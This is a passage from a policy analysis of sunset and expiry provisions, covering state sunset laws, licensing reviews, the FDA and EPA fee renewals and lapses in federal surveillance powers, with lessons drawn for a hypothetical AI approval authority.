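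The two figures are different results, because they start from different levels of output. A gain of $14,000 is 59.8 per cent of about $23,000, while a gain of $9,000 is 27 per cent of about $33,000. The estimates probably cover different periods or use different comparison states. The lower figure applies to the first ten years after adoption, and the deposit's description gives no time limit for the higher one. Quandt also reports that the average effect becomes "meaningfully smaller" after excluding states without a good match. Some early adopters show large gains, and some groups of later adopters show smaller gains or losses.

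The estimate depends heavily on which states the researchers include. For example, Alaska has a comprehensive sunset law, and it began sending oil through its new pipeline in 1977, just as sunset laws were spreading. If Alaska is among the early adopters, researchers who compare them with states that had no oil would attribute some of the oil money to the law.

Even the lower figure is very hard to believe. To be 27 per cent richer after ten years, a state would have to grow about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have. American output per person grows by roughly 2 per cent a year in the long run, so a sunset law would have more than doubled a typical state's growth for a decade. If the 35 or so states with sunset laws in 1982 had economies of average size and each gained 27 per cent, national output would have risen by about 19 per cent, and a boom confined to those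 states would have been hard to miss.

Much larger political changes seem to have smaller effects. *Democracy in Decline*, a study of countries between 1999 and 2023, estimates that moving from democracy to autocracy cuts income per person by about 1.5 per cent on average, and by 4 to 6 per cent after two decades. Kansas cut income tax sharply in 2012, partly to stimulate its economy. *Effects of Kansas' Tax Reform of 2012* (Hayes, 2017) compared the state with a synthetic control and found no increase in output per person, although income tax revenue fell to almost 50 per cent below the control's. Several versions of the same method in *Doubly Robust Proximal Synthetic Controls* (2022) all suggest that the tax cut reduced output.

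It is also hard to see where so much money would have come from. Quandt suggests that early reviews cleared a backlog of useless agencies and programmes and imposed financial discipline. That could produce a one-time gain, but many of the agencies that states abolished were tiny or already inactive. Texas's own estimate of its savings since 1985 comes to about $35 in total for each current resident. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) offers that estimate as proof that sunset reviews work. Budget savings don't capture all economic gains, since better rules could help private firms without saving the state any money. But clearing a backlog is not enough to explain the gap between $35 over four decades and $9,000 a year.

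The method can also mislead. Zdrojewski and Butler (2021), in *Are two-way fixed-effect difference-in-differences estimates blowing smoke*, examined how states relaxed their limits on bank branches in different years and found that estimates changed with the number of years in the data. As a check, they tested the effect on cigarette purchases, which banking rules should not have changed. Their warning concerns a common older version of difference-in-differences, so it may not apply fully to Quandt and Jones. Still, it would be valuable to run a similar check on sunset laws by pretending that each law began five years early. If output seemed to jump at the false date, something other than the law would be responsible.

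### Tennessee

Synthetic control gave a robust result for only one state, Tennessee, where the estimated gain was about $3,000 per person. The estimated gains in New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, were too uncertain to rely on. Idaho's reset was too recent to evaluate. One robust result among three states is not strong evidence. Three independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one.

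Sources also disagree about when Tennessee's law began. The Cicero Institute dates its adoption to 1991, but Sobel and Dove date the expiry of new rules to 1982. The dates may refer to different versions of the law. If rules were already expiring in 1982, the researchers matched Tennessee to other states using years when the law was already in force, and a gain after 1991 would need another cause.

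Quandt concludes that sunset laws work when the threat of expiry is credible, and recommends that states avoid automatic extensions. Tennessee's legislature was extending almost every rule, so renewal there looks close to the formality that critics describe, even though the state's law may be strict as written.

### When reviewers advised ending a licence

Occupational licensing offers a more direct test, because reviewers sometimes recommend ending a licence and the legislature then has to decide. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched the records of legislative auditors and reports from an association of licensing officials. They found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation.

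Sunset reviews clearly contributed to two of the eight cases, both in Colorado. The state stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981, and after a 1994 review it stopped licensing egg candlers, who check eggs by holding them up to a light. Courts ended two of the other licences, and Virginia stopped licensing naturopaths in 1972, before any state had a sunset law. In four of the eight cases, people soon tried to bring the licence back.

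Reviewers rarely recommended ending a licence, and when they did, legislatures usually refused. The table gives some of the recommendations that failed.

| State | Licence that reviewers advised ending | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Barbers and beauty workers | At least three times since the 1980s |
| Colorado | Manicurists and cosmeticians | 1999 |
| Colorado | Respiratory therapists | 2004 |
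| Maryland | Foresters | 1982, 1992 and 2012 |
| Maryland | Interior designers | 2003 |
| Maryland | Environmental sanitarians | 2011 |

Thornton and Timmons did not count every recommendation, so their study does not show how often recommendations were refused overall. But Maryland's foresters kept their licence through three unfavourable reviews over 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an expiry date forces a regulator to justify itself.

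Their main explanation is lobbying by the licensed professions. Abolishing a licence costs practitioners a lot, while each customer gains only a little. Licensing boards also usually cover their own costs from fees, so closing one saves the state nothing and may lose it money. The economist William White adds that practitioners have more to lose from abolition than they had to gain when the licence began. When a state introduces a licence, it often exempts people already in the trade, so the supply of workers shrinks and wages rise only slowly. When it abolishes the licence, newcomers can enter at once and wages may fall immediately.

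States seem to examine proposed licences more rigorously than existing ones. Some hold "sunrise" reviews before licensing an occupation. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022) found that about 80 per cent of these reviews did not recommend a licence. The institute campaigns against licensing, and weak proposals may be more common than weak existing licences. Still, the contrast suggests that reviewers and legislators are more willing to reject a licence before a profession has built its business around it.

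Licence removals became much more common after 2015. Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons (2021), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, counted 35 in seven states over about five years. Twenty of these came from a single Rhode Island budget act, which covered auctioneers, kickboxers and people who clean beer lines. Most of the others also came from broad campaigns to cut licensing, often led by governors, rather than from an agency's expiry date. Some removals had very little effect. When Idaho abolished its licence for cemeterians, nobody had been appointed to the board for three decades, and the board had issued no licences in that time.

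Legislatures can therefore remove licences without waiting for them to expire, if enough politicians want to. In 2014 the Texas sunset staff proposed ending six health-occupation licences, but the final report to the legislature left this out. Texas later removed dozens of minor licences through sunset bills, but it did so during the same national turn against licensing, so the change in politics may explain some of its success.

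Legislators often sided with the regulated group against their own reviewers, as when barbers and foresters wanted to keep their regulators. This matters for an AI approval authority because developers who wanted a weaker authority could use the same kind of influence to get one.

### Measuring capture and safety

A state with fewer rules may have removed bad ones, or it may have stopped protecting people. Sobel and Dove give the example of West Virginia, which limited taxi drivers to eight hours a day to prevent accidents caused by fatigue. Drivers responded by going faster and taking fewer breaks, and accidents rose even though there were fewer taxis on the road. Researchers discovered this by looking at accidents, and could not have discovered it by counting regulations.

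Spending and output can both improve while the risk of a disaster grows. An AI approval authority could save money by testing models less thoroughly, and output might rise for years because developers released models sooner. If a dangerous model caused a disaster after a study ended, the study's data would still show a success.

A better study would compare individual regulators rather than whole states. For example, researchers could follow medical boards in states with different renewal years. Legislatures often set these dates many years ahead, so a board's recent performance usually doesn't affect when it comes up for renewal. The researchers would leave out boards that were given a short term because legislators were already worried about them.

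Researchers would also need to separate the effect of expiry from that of review. Comparing Ohio with Nebraska may help. Under a law in effect since 2019, Ohio's licensing boards expire every six years unless the legislature reauthorizes them. Under a 2018 law, Nebraska's legislative committees review a fifth of the state's occupational regulations each year, but the regulations do not expire automatically. If similar boards improved more in Ohio than in Nebraska, expiry might be the reason, though two states are too few to be sure. The database assembled for *A 50-State Review of Regulatory Procedures* (Baugus, Bose and Broughel, 2022) could help researchers find more states to match. The Mercatus Center's State RegData, which uses software to scan state administrative codes, could show whether the volume of rules also changed.

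To detect capture, the researchers would compare the regulated group's written requests with the regulator's actions before and after renewal. They would also compare penalties for similar offences. They should measure strictness towards newcomers separately from leniency towards established members, because combining the two could make a captured board look balanced.

Safety decisions need a different test. An independent panel could decide a random sample of old applications again, without knowing what the regulator had decided or whether a renewal was near. Suppose regulators approved 10 of every 100 applications the panel considered unsafe before renewal, and 16 afterwards. If similar regulators with no renewal went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of renewal would be four more approvals per 100 unsafe applications. The panel would also have to count the safe applications that regulators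 refused, since a regulator could avoid every unsafe approval by refusing everything.

Such comparisons would work best for regulators that decide thousands of cases. An AI approval authority might decide only a few dozen a year, and serious accidents might be too rare to compare. Researchers could still check whether, in the year before its renewal, the authority demanded the same tests, allowed the same exceptions and spent as long on each model as in other years.

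## Who bargains when a regulator comes up for renewal

Most of the regulators in those studies license trades. Two federal agencies do work closer to that of an AI approval authority. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals before companies may make them for sale. Both charge companies fees that cover part of the cost of review, and their authority to charge those fees expires while their duty to review continues.

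A company with a new drug or chemical earns nothing from it until the agency decides, so it has little to gain from a lapse that leaves the agency short of reviewers. If these companies benefit from renewals, they probably do so by changing how the agency works rather than by shutting it down.

### What drug companies pay for

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products. The companies wanted faster decisions and the FDA needed money for reviewers. Each authorization lasts five years. Congress has renewed the program six times, and the current authorization expires on 30 September 2027. Fees have recently paid for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on drug review, so a long lapse would seriously damage that work.

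In return, the FDA makes promises in a "commitment letter", which it negotiates with the industry before each renewal. It currently aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications for entirely new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90 per cent of priority applications within six. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 through 2027*, also covers major disputes with companies, proposed brand names and orders that halt clinical trials. The targets concern timing and procedure, so the FDA can meet a review deadline by rejecting a drug.

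### A round of talks, from 2025 to 2027

The FDA and the industry had finished negotiating the 2027 renewal by May 2026, and the FDA must send the result to Congress by 15 January 2027. The table shows the steps, drawn mainly from the FDA's web page *PDUFA VIII* and the law firm Akin Gump's guide to the deal, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

| Date | Step | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Opening public meeting | Anyone |
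| November 2025 to spring 2026 | Negotiating sessions | The FDA and industry |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | Consultation meetings | The FDA, patient groups and consumer groups |
| 14 August 2026 | Publication of the proposed letter | The FDA |
| 16 September to 16 October 2026 | Public meeting and final month for comments | Anyone |
| By 15 January 2027 | Final letter and recommendations go to Congress | The FDA |
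| By 30 September 2027 | Renewal or lapse | Congress and the president |

The industry had far more time with the FDA than patients did. By 9 January 2026 the FDA had listed 57 meetings with industry and three with other groups. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, puts the final number of negotiating sessions at 127. The FDA's seventh consultation meeting with patient and consumer groups, on 20 May, lasted half an hour and was held mainly to confirm that the negotiations with industry had ended, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026).

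Meeting counts exaggerate the imbalance, because six groups of negotiators worked in parallel and many of their sessions covered technical matters such as the size of the agency's cash reserve. The difference in roles matters more. Industry negotiators, led in part by the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026), proposed wording for the letter and accepted or rejected the FDA's, while patient and consumer groups heard summaries and gave their views. By the sixth consultation meeting, in April, the FDA was already presenting an overview of the proposed agreement. At that meeting, these groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA (2026).

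Industry even helped write the commitments about patients. One passage of the letter covers "patient experience data", which is evidence of how a disease and its treatment affect patients' lives. According to FDA minutes, industry agreed to one of the agency's changes to this passage, and the two sides then settled on revisions that industry had proposed.

The public can check much of this because the FDA publishes minutes of the talks, but the minutes are summaries, and readers can't always tell from them why one side gave way. In Texas, by contrast, early comments to the Sunset Commission stay confidential.

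### What each side obtained

Industry won its clearest concession on early trials abroad. The Trump administration wanted more companies to run their first human trials in the United States. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for running them overseas, but by April the agency and industry were discussing a $2 million discount for running them at home. Under the August letter, companies pay half the application fee if the application includes data from a new early trial based in the United States.

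The FDA won other points. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business fee waiver. Companies would also pay half the usual application fee when they first sought to extend certain rare-disease drugs to a common disease, which would close a gap in the fee rules.

Companies would get more contact with reviewers and more warning of problems. If the FDA refused certain kinds of face-to-face meeting, it would have to explain why a written answer was enough. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomes two new meetings about factories, one of them three to six months before a company applies. The Chamber says factory problems often delay drugs with strong clinical results. The FDA would also comment on a drug's label one or two months before its target date for a decision.

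Patient groups would get up to ten workshops on rare diseases, a public meeting by 2030, and at least two sets of case studies showing how the FDA had used patient experience data. These commitments are weaker than the ones to companies, because the FDA could hold every workshop without changing any decision. Patients do share in some of the industry's gains. A faster review helps someone with an untreated disease if the drug works, and the FDA would keep spending fee money on monitoring drugs already on sale.

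The deal would also give the FDA less money. Akin Gump reports a net cut of about $48 million in the base amount that the agency collects, mostly because of expected administrative savings. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first agreement in 30 years to get shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring. The previous letter was 71 pages long, and Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* described a trend of "goal inflation", in which each renewal added more promises. A cheaper deal suits companies only if the savings are real, because slower reviews would hurt them too. The agency would set aside money to rebuild its staff to the 2025 level. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new provision that gives reviewers some flexibility by letting the FDA choose to extend a target date once.

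An AI approval authority that negotiated its own targets would bargain with a narrower group of companies than a drug regulator does. Hundreds of companies develop drugs, and their interests differ, but only a handful build the most advanced AI models. Those few developers would know more about their models than the authority did, and the authority might depend on their fees.

### What Congress adds

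The FDA's package to Congress for the 2022 renewal included proposed statutory language, a marked-up copy of existing law, the performance goals and a summary of public comments (Congressional Record, 2022). Legislators therefore start with a draft that the regulator and the industry have already discussed at length. They can change it, but a major change may disrupt the agreement when the expiry date is only months away.

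Congress has often used the renewal bill for other purposes. In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to raise the risk of heart attacks, it used the bill to let the FDA order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. In 2012 it added a faster route for promising new treatments, which companies welcomed. In 2017 it required the FDA to let people buy some hearing aids without a prescription.

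The 2007 law is strong evidence that renewals can strengthen regulators as well as weaken them. The industry needed the fee bill, and legislators used it to give the FDA safety powers it had lacked. But a drug scandal had made those powers popular, and Congress might have granted them without a fee deadline.

In 2022, with little time left, Congress settled for a simple renewal that omitted most such additions. According to the FDA, President Joe Biden signed it on 30 September, the day the fees were due to expire, as part of a stopgap spending law. Congress passed several of the omitted drug measures in another spending law that December.

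Congress will probably renew the fees again. According to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a senior FDA official does not expect the 2026 election results to affect the renewal. That is plausible because drug companies and the agency both want the money to continue, but the new Democratic majorities may not accept the letter as written.

### Faster decisions and safer ones

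According to the Chamber of Commerce, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug when Congress created the fees. The median approval time is now 12 months for a standard application and eight for a priority one. Those medians match the ten-month and six-month targets plus the two months the FDA takes to accept an application, so the targets apparently strongly affect when reviewers decide.

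In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee programme had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew over safety at no more than about 56,000 years, even assuming the programme was to blame for all of it.

Targets can also lead to rushed decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched just before the target dates. Drugs approved in the last two months before a target were several times as likely as others to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and safety withdrawals are so rare that the estimate is imprecise, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger analysis in 2012. Another possible explanation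 is that difficult applications take longer and so reach the deadline more often, although the researchers tried to allow for differences between drugs.

These studies examine the target date for each application and do not show whether reviewers behave differently as the fee authority nears expiry. They still matter for renewals because companies obtain the targets by bargaining over the fees. If AI developers won a 90-day limit on reviews in the same way, an authority might approve a model on day 89 with important tests unfinished.

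According to another background paper from BIO (2026), the fees have paid for extra reviewers and safety specialists and for better computer systems, alongside continued funding from Congress. A permanent fee law could have paid for the same things, but expiry adds a regular chance to correct the terms. Under the proposed letter, independent assessors would study how the FDA handles first reviews and publish an interim report by March 2030 and a final one by March 2032, in time for the next renewal. Without the renewal deadline, the FDA and Congress could more easily ignore the reports.

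### The chemical fees

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical if the EPA took no action within 90 days. Congress amended the law in 2016 to require the agency to review every new chemical, and authorized fees for ten years to help pay for the reviews. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under Biden, told a Senate hearing that between 1976 and 2016, 80 per cent of new chemicals had entered commerce without a formal safety review. In some cases the EPA was reasonably confident that the chemical was safe, but in others the 90 days had run out.

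The law allows the EPA to recover up to 25 per cent of the programme's costs through fees, but it has usually collected much less than the quarter that people in this debate often cite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), the agency took in between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024. The EPA allocated the programme an average of about $60 million a year from 2016 to 2022, and $82.8 million in each of the next two years, so fees supplied less than a tenth of the money in an ordinary year. They reached $28.6 million in 2021, when a new round of studies of existing chemicals began, and the agency expected about $26 million in 2026 for the same reason.

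The deadline still gave the chemical industry a chance to seek changes to the law. In September 2025, a year before the fees were due to expire, more than 100 industry groups wrote to congressional leaders. Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025) reports that they called the renewal a "ripe opportunity" to improve the law. In *Congress Must Act*, the American Chemistry Council, the main trade group, says that Congress traditionally uses fee renewals to change the programmes they pay for. The council wanted faster reviews of new chemicals, and it wanted the EPA to consider existing workplace protections when judging how dangerous a chemical was.

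The industry had reason to complain about delays. In SmartBrief's *TSCA at 10*, an interview published as sponsored content, the council's chief executive, Chris Jahn, said that about 440 new chemicals were waiting for a decision. More than 90 per cent had passed the 90-day limit, and over 300 had waited more than a year. Jahn wanted Congress to link the renewal to the EPA's performance.

Freedhoff, who had helped to negotiate the 2016 law, saw the purpose of the deadline differently. At the March hearing (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026), she said that Congress had modelled the fees on those for pesticides, whose renewals had passed with unanimous support because they included only changes that everyone accepted. She did not think a fee renewal should force legislators to rewrite the whole law.

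### A change in the burden of proof

The most important dispute was over how much evidence the EPA would need to restrict a new chemical. It can currently do so if the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. The Senate draft would have required it to find that such a risk was more likely than not. Senator Alex Padilla objected that the agency could then do nothing about a chemical with a 45 per cent chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse added that the EPA might not have enough data early in a review to meet the higher standard, even if it would have enough later.

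Richard Engler, who testified for a coalition of companies and trade groups, replied that the EPA was much too strict in practice. It had placed restrictions on 85 to 90 per cent of new chemicals. Engler said the agency wanted about 99 per cent confidence that a chemical was safe before allowing it without restrictions.

Both could be right, because the present standard may produce some pointless restrictions and the proposed one would allow some serious dangers. A 50 per cent threshold applies however bad the harm would be. If an AI approval law used the same test, the authority would have to approve a model with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

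The draft would also have let companies skip the EPA's review for some chemicals that it treated as equivalent to ones already on the market, most of which the agency had never reviewed. It would have required the EPA to produce new programmes, rules and guidance, mostly within a year, and Freedhoff warned that the extra work would slow reviews down. About a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the previous year, and its chemicals office had about 40 fewer people than the roughly 360 it had under Biden.

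Whitehouse thought the industry had already captured the EPA, because former industry officials were running its chemicals office. If so, the industry gained that influence through presidential appointments, without needing an expiring law. In his interview, Jahn praised the administration's changes but pointed out that the next administration could reverse them. The industry therefore still had a reason to want a new statute, and the fee deadline was a chance to make the changes permanent.

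### An extension without the changes

The industry has not obtained the amendments so far. On 2 September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended the chemical fees to 11 December. Congress postponed the wider changes as the midterm elections approached, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). Bergeson's law firm also employs Engler, so this account comes from people close to the industry.

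The deadline did get legislators' attention. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) lists five hearings, two committee drafts and a separate bill. But the amendments needed votes from both parties, and the two drafts differed widely. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley Rein, shows that the House draft would revise many parts of the statute, while the Senate draft concentrates on new chemicals. Some environmental groups opposed reopening the 2016 law at all. Whitehouse was willing to support a simple renewal, so Democrats could refuse the other changes without endangering the fees.

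The next decision is due within days. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought in November that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not make substantive changes. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that legislators expect another stopgap spending law, lasting until February or March. If that law extends the fees for the same period, the industry will have another chance to ask for amendments, but by then Democrats will control both chambers.

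The easy extension protected the regulator from changes its defenders disliked, but it would have protected a bad law just as well. Repeated short extensions also make it hard for an agency to hire, because it cannot promise that its funding will last.

### Texas and the must-pass bill

Chemical companies asked for lighter regulation, but the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours smaller government, argues that the sunset process in Texas has let special interests increase the size and scope of state government. A group that gets its proposal into a must-pass renewal bill can avoid the scrutiny the proposal would face as a separate bill.

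The foundation would repeal the provisions that it thinks make sunset bills must-pass. It also wants the Sunset Commission to concentrate on abolishing or merging agencies and leave policy changes to other legislative committees. Its description of the incentives is convincing, because licensed professions often want stricter rules for newcomers and a renewal bill is a convenient place to put them.

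But expanding a regulator's powers does not prove that a special interest won. The prescription-database rule that Texas put into its health boards' renewal bills in 2017 enlarged government, and it may also have prevented addiction. Texas also used sunset bills to deregulate minor trades, which the foundation would presumably welcome. Under the foundation's proposal, a reviewer could recommend closing an agency but would find it harder to get the agency reformed.

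Legislators can also use an agency's renewal to pursue unrelated goals. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to expire along with four boards for psychologists and other mental health workers. Conservative members of the House delayed business until a deadline passed, which killed a bill that would have kept the boards going. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick then refused to let the Senate pass its own version unless the House acted on two of his priorities, which were limiting property tax increases and restricting which public toilets transgender people could use.

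The regular session ended without a renewal, and the boards' wind-up year would run out before the next regular session, so Governor Greg Abbott had to call a special session for July. Abbott put the boards first on the agenda and added 19 other subjects once the Senate had dealt with the boards. Legislators extended the boards to 2019, but the bathroom bill and the property tax bill failed.

Patrick's threat brought the legislature back but did not get the two bills passed. It gave him leverage because almost everyone wanted Texas to keep licensing doctors, and it did not require anyone to dislike the Medical Board. An AI approval authority that came up for renewal could give politicians just as much leverage, especially if developers could not release models without it.

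### Lobbying data that would settle the question

The drug and chemical cases show that industries organize around renewal dates, but they don't show how much influence industries gain from those dates. Federal lobbyists report their total spending every quarter and list the bills they worked on, but they don't report how much they spent on each bill. A drug company's total for 2022 therefore combines spending on the fee renewal with spending on drug prices, taxes and patents. To measure the added influence, researchers would need to know how much the company spent on each bill and what it asked for.

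They would also need a comparison with companies that pay permanent fees, such as tobacco companies, whose FDA fees have no expiry date. If lobbying by drug companies rose by 20 per cent in renewal years and lobbying by tobacco companies rose by 5 per cent, the renewals might account for the other 15 points. The two industries are very different, so a single year would prove little. But the drug fee renewals alternate between election years, such as 2022, and non-election years, such as 2017, which would help to separate the effect of a renewal from that of a campaign. They would need to make the same comparisons for donations to members of the committees that write the fee bills.

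Spending alone can mislead, because an industry that takes part in the negotiations may not need to spend much. The FDA's minutes allow a more direct test. Researchers could list every proposal from companies and patient groups, grade each by its likely effect on patients, and record which ones reached the final letter and the law. A comparison with the European Medicines Agency, which charges fees under a law with no expiry date, could suggest which of the adopted terms companies obtain without a renewal.

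The purpose of the companies' extra spending would matter most. If most of it supported a simple renewal, legislators were probably collecting money from an industry that needed its regulator, and the public may have lost little protection. If companies spent it seeking weaker standards of evidence or shorter reviews, and legislators then adopted them, the deadline was making the regulator worse.

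## What happened when federal and state powers reached their expiry dates

Congress extended the chemical fees in September 2026 before they ran out, but legislators sometimes fail to act in time. A power that reaches its expiry date may return with reforms, or legislators may let it end because they no longer want it. It may also lapse by accident, when most legislators want to keep some form of it but cannot agree on a bill.

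The best-known American cases include all three outcomes. They help show what stops during a lapse and how quickly legislators respond, but they are a poor guide to how common each outcome is, because people remember the expiries that caused trouble.

### Reform: the telephone-records power

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the FBI's power to obtain business records in terrorism and spying investigations. This power, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and the length of each call. A secret court approved the orders. Renewals in 2010 and 2011 did not expose the programme, and the public learned of it only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked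 one of the court's orders.

The next expiry date was 1 June 2015. In November 2014, a reform bill had won 58 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorize bulk collection, and the House passed a new version of the bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88. That bill also fell short of 60 in the Senate, with 57 votes, and an extension of the old law won only 45.

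On the evening of 31 May, hours before the power expired, the Senate voted 77 to 17 to take up the bill it had blocked eight days earlier. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who thought the reform too weak, delayed the final vote past midnight, so the power lapsed and the NSA stopped bulk collection. On 2 June the Senate passed the bill by 67 to 32 and President Barack Obama signed it. The government could resume bulk collection for a six-month transition. After that, the records stayed with the phone companies, and agencies had to request them using specific search terms.

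This is the best federal evidence that an expiry date can force reform. Many senators wanted to renew the old law unchanged, and if it had been permanent, they could have kept the programme by blocking the reform. Because the law was about to expire, they had to choose between accepting the reform and losing the power. But the leak and the court ruling had already put the programme in serious trouble, and earlier expiry dates had achieved nothing without that pressure.

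The same power expired again on 15 March 2020. Each chamber passed a renewal bill, but the House dropped the effort after President Donald Trump threatened a veto. Congress had not restored the power five years later. A savings clause let the FBI keep using it in investigations that had begun before the expiry date. The NSA had also given up the phone-records programme by then, so legislators had less reason to hurry than in 2015.

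### Deliberate expiry: the independent counsel law

Congress created independent counsels after the Watergate scandal so that presidents could not control investigations of their own officials. A panel of judges appointed each counsel at the attorney general's request. Republicans turned against the law during Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. They blocked its renewal in 1992, and it lapsed for about 18 months until a Democratic Congress revived it in June 1994.

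Kenneth Starr, an independent counsel under the revived law, conducted the investigation that led to President Bill Clinton's impeachment. By 1999 many Democrats disliked the law as much as Republicans did. Attorney General Janet Reno, who had supported the 1994 revival, opposed renewal, and so did Starr. The law expired on 30 June 1999 and Congress did not bring it back.

The expiry ended new appointments, but a savings clause let existing counsels finish their work. David Barrett's investigation of Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, went on until 2006. The Justice Department replaced the system with its own rules for special counsels, whom the attorney general appoints and can remove for misconduct or other good cause.

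Gersen's case for deciding in stages fits this history well. Legislators had seen the law used against both parties for two decades, and when they let it expire they knew far more about it than in 1978. A less flattering explanation is that politicians disliked a watchdog with power over them. Both probably contributed, and an expiry date makes it easy to abolish a watchdog for either reason, because nobody has to vote to abolish it.

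### How Section 702 came to lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification that set out the agencies' procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could approve it for up to a year. The agencies did not need a court order for each target. The government estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a roundup from the anoni.net community.

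Foreign targets communicate with Americans, so the agencies collect some Americans' messages too. The FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. The main dispute at renewals has been whether it should need one.

Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, and some renewals have changed it substantially. The 2024 renewal made more than 50 changes, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*. The renewal also wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. About half of that drop came in 2023, before the renewal, so the new law cannot explain all of it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants a warrant requirement, told CyberScoop in April 2026 that she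 did not think anyone knew what good the 2024 changes had done.

That renewal lasted two years. In April 2026 Congress passed only a 10-day extension and then a 45-day one, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The House passed a three-year renewal at the end of April, but it stalled in the Senate. A group of Republicans, including Representative Thomas Massie, refused to support any renewal without a warrant requirement.

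*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that in late May, legislators seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and had used that job to promote mortgage-fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while he was in line to oversee it.

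On 11 June the House voted down a short extension of Section 702. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed it. That afternoon Trump announced a permanent nominee, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, but said Pulte would still do the job for a short while. Section 702 expired for the first time the next day, after both chambers had left town.

Although the House voted knowingly, this counts as an accidental lapse because most members of Congress wanted some version of the power. The expiry date gave Democrats a way to object to an appointment that the president could make without them. Five days later Trump announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated bill on voter identification and elections.

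### Why collection continued

Because of a savings clause, the lapse stopped very little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), any order, authorization or directive under the repealed law stays in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved a new certification in March, according to three people familiar with the process cited in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). The agencies could therefore keep collecting messages for nine months after the lapse.

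Companies still had to cooperate, and they kept their protection from lawsuits for doing so. Some legislators worried that a company might go to court and stop handing over data while the case was pending. Goitein thought such a challenge would fail quickly, because the court has 30 days to decide and a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The court had also held in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, agreed that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but called it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could so easily remove.

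Before the surveillance power lapsed, Speaker Mike Johnson warned that roughly 65 per cent of the president's daily security briefing depended on it. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that by 15 July House talks had stalled and legislators had turned to other priorities. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he had not discussed the subject with the White House since the expiry. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, described the surveillance as "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

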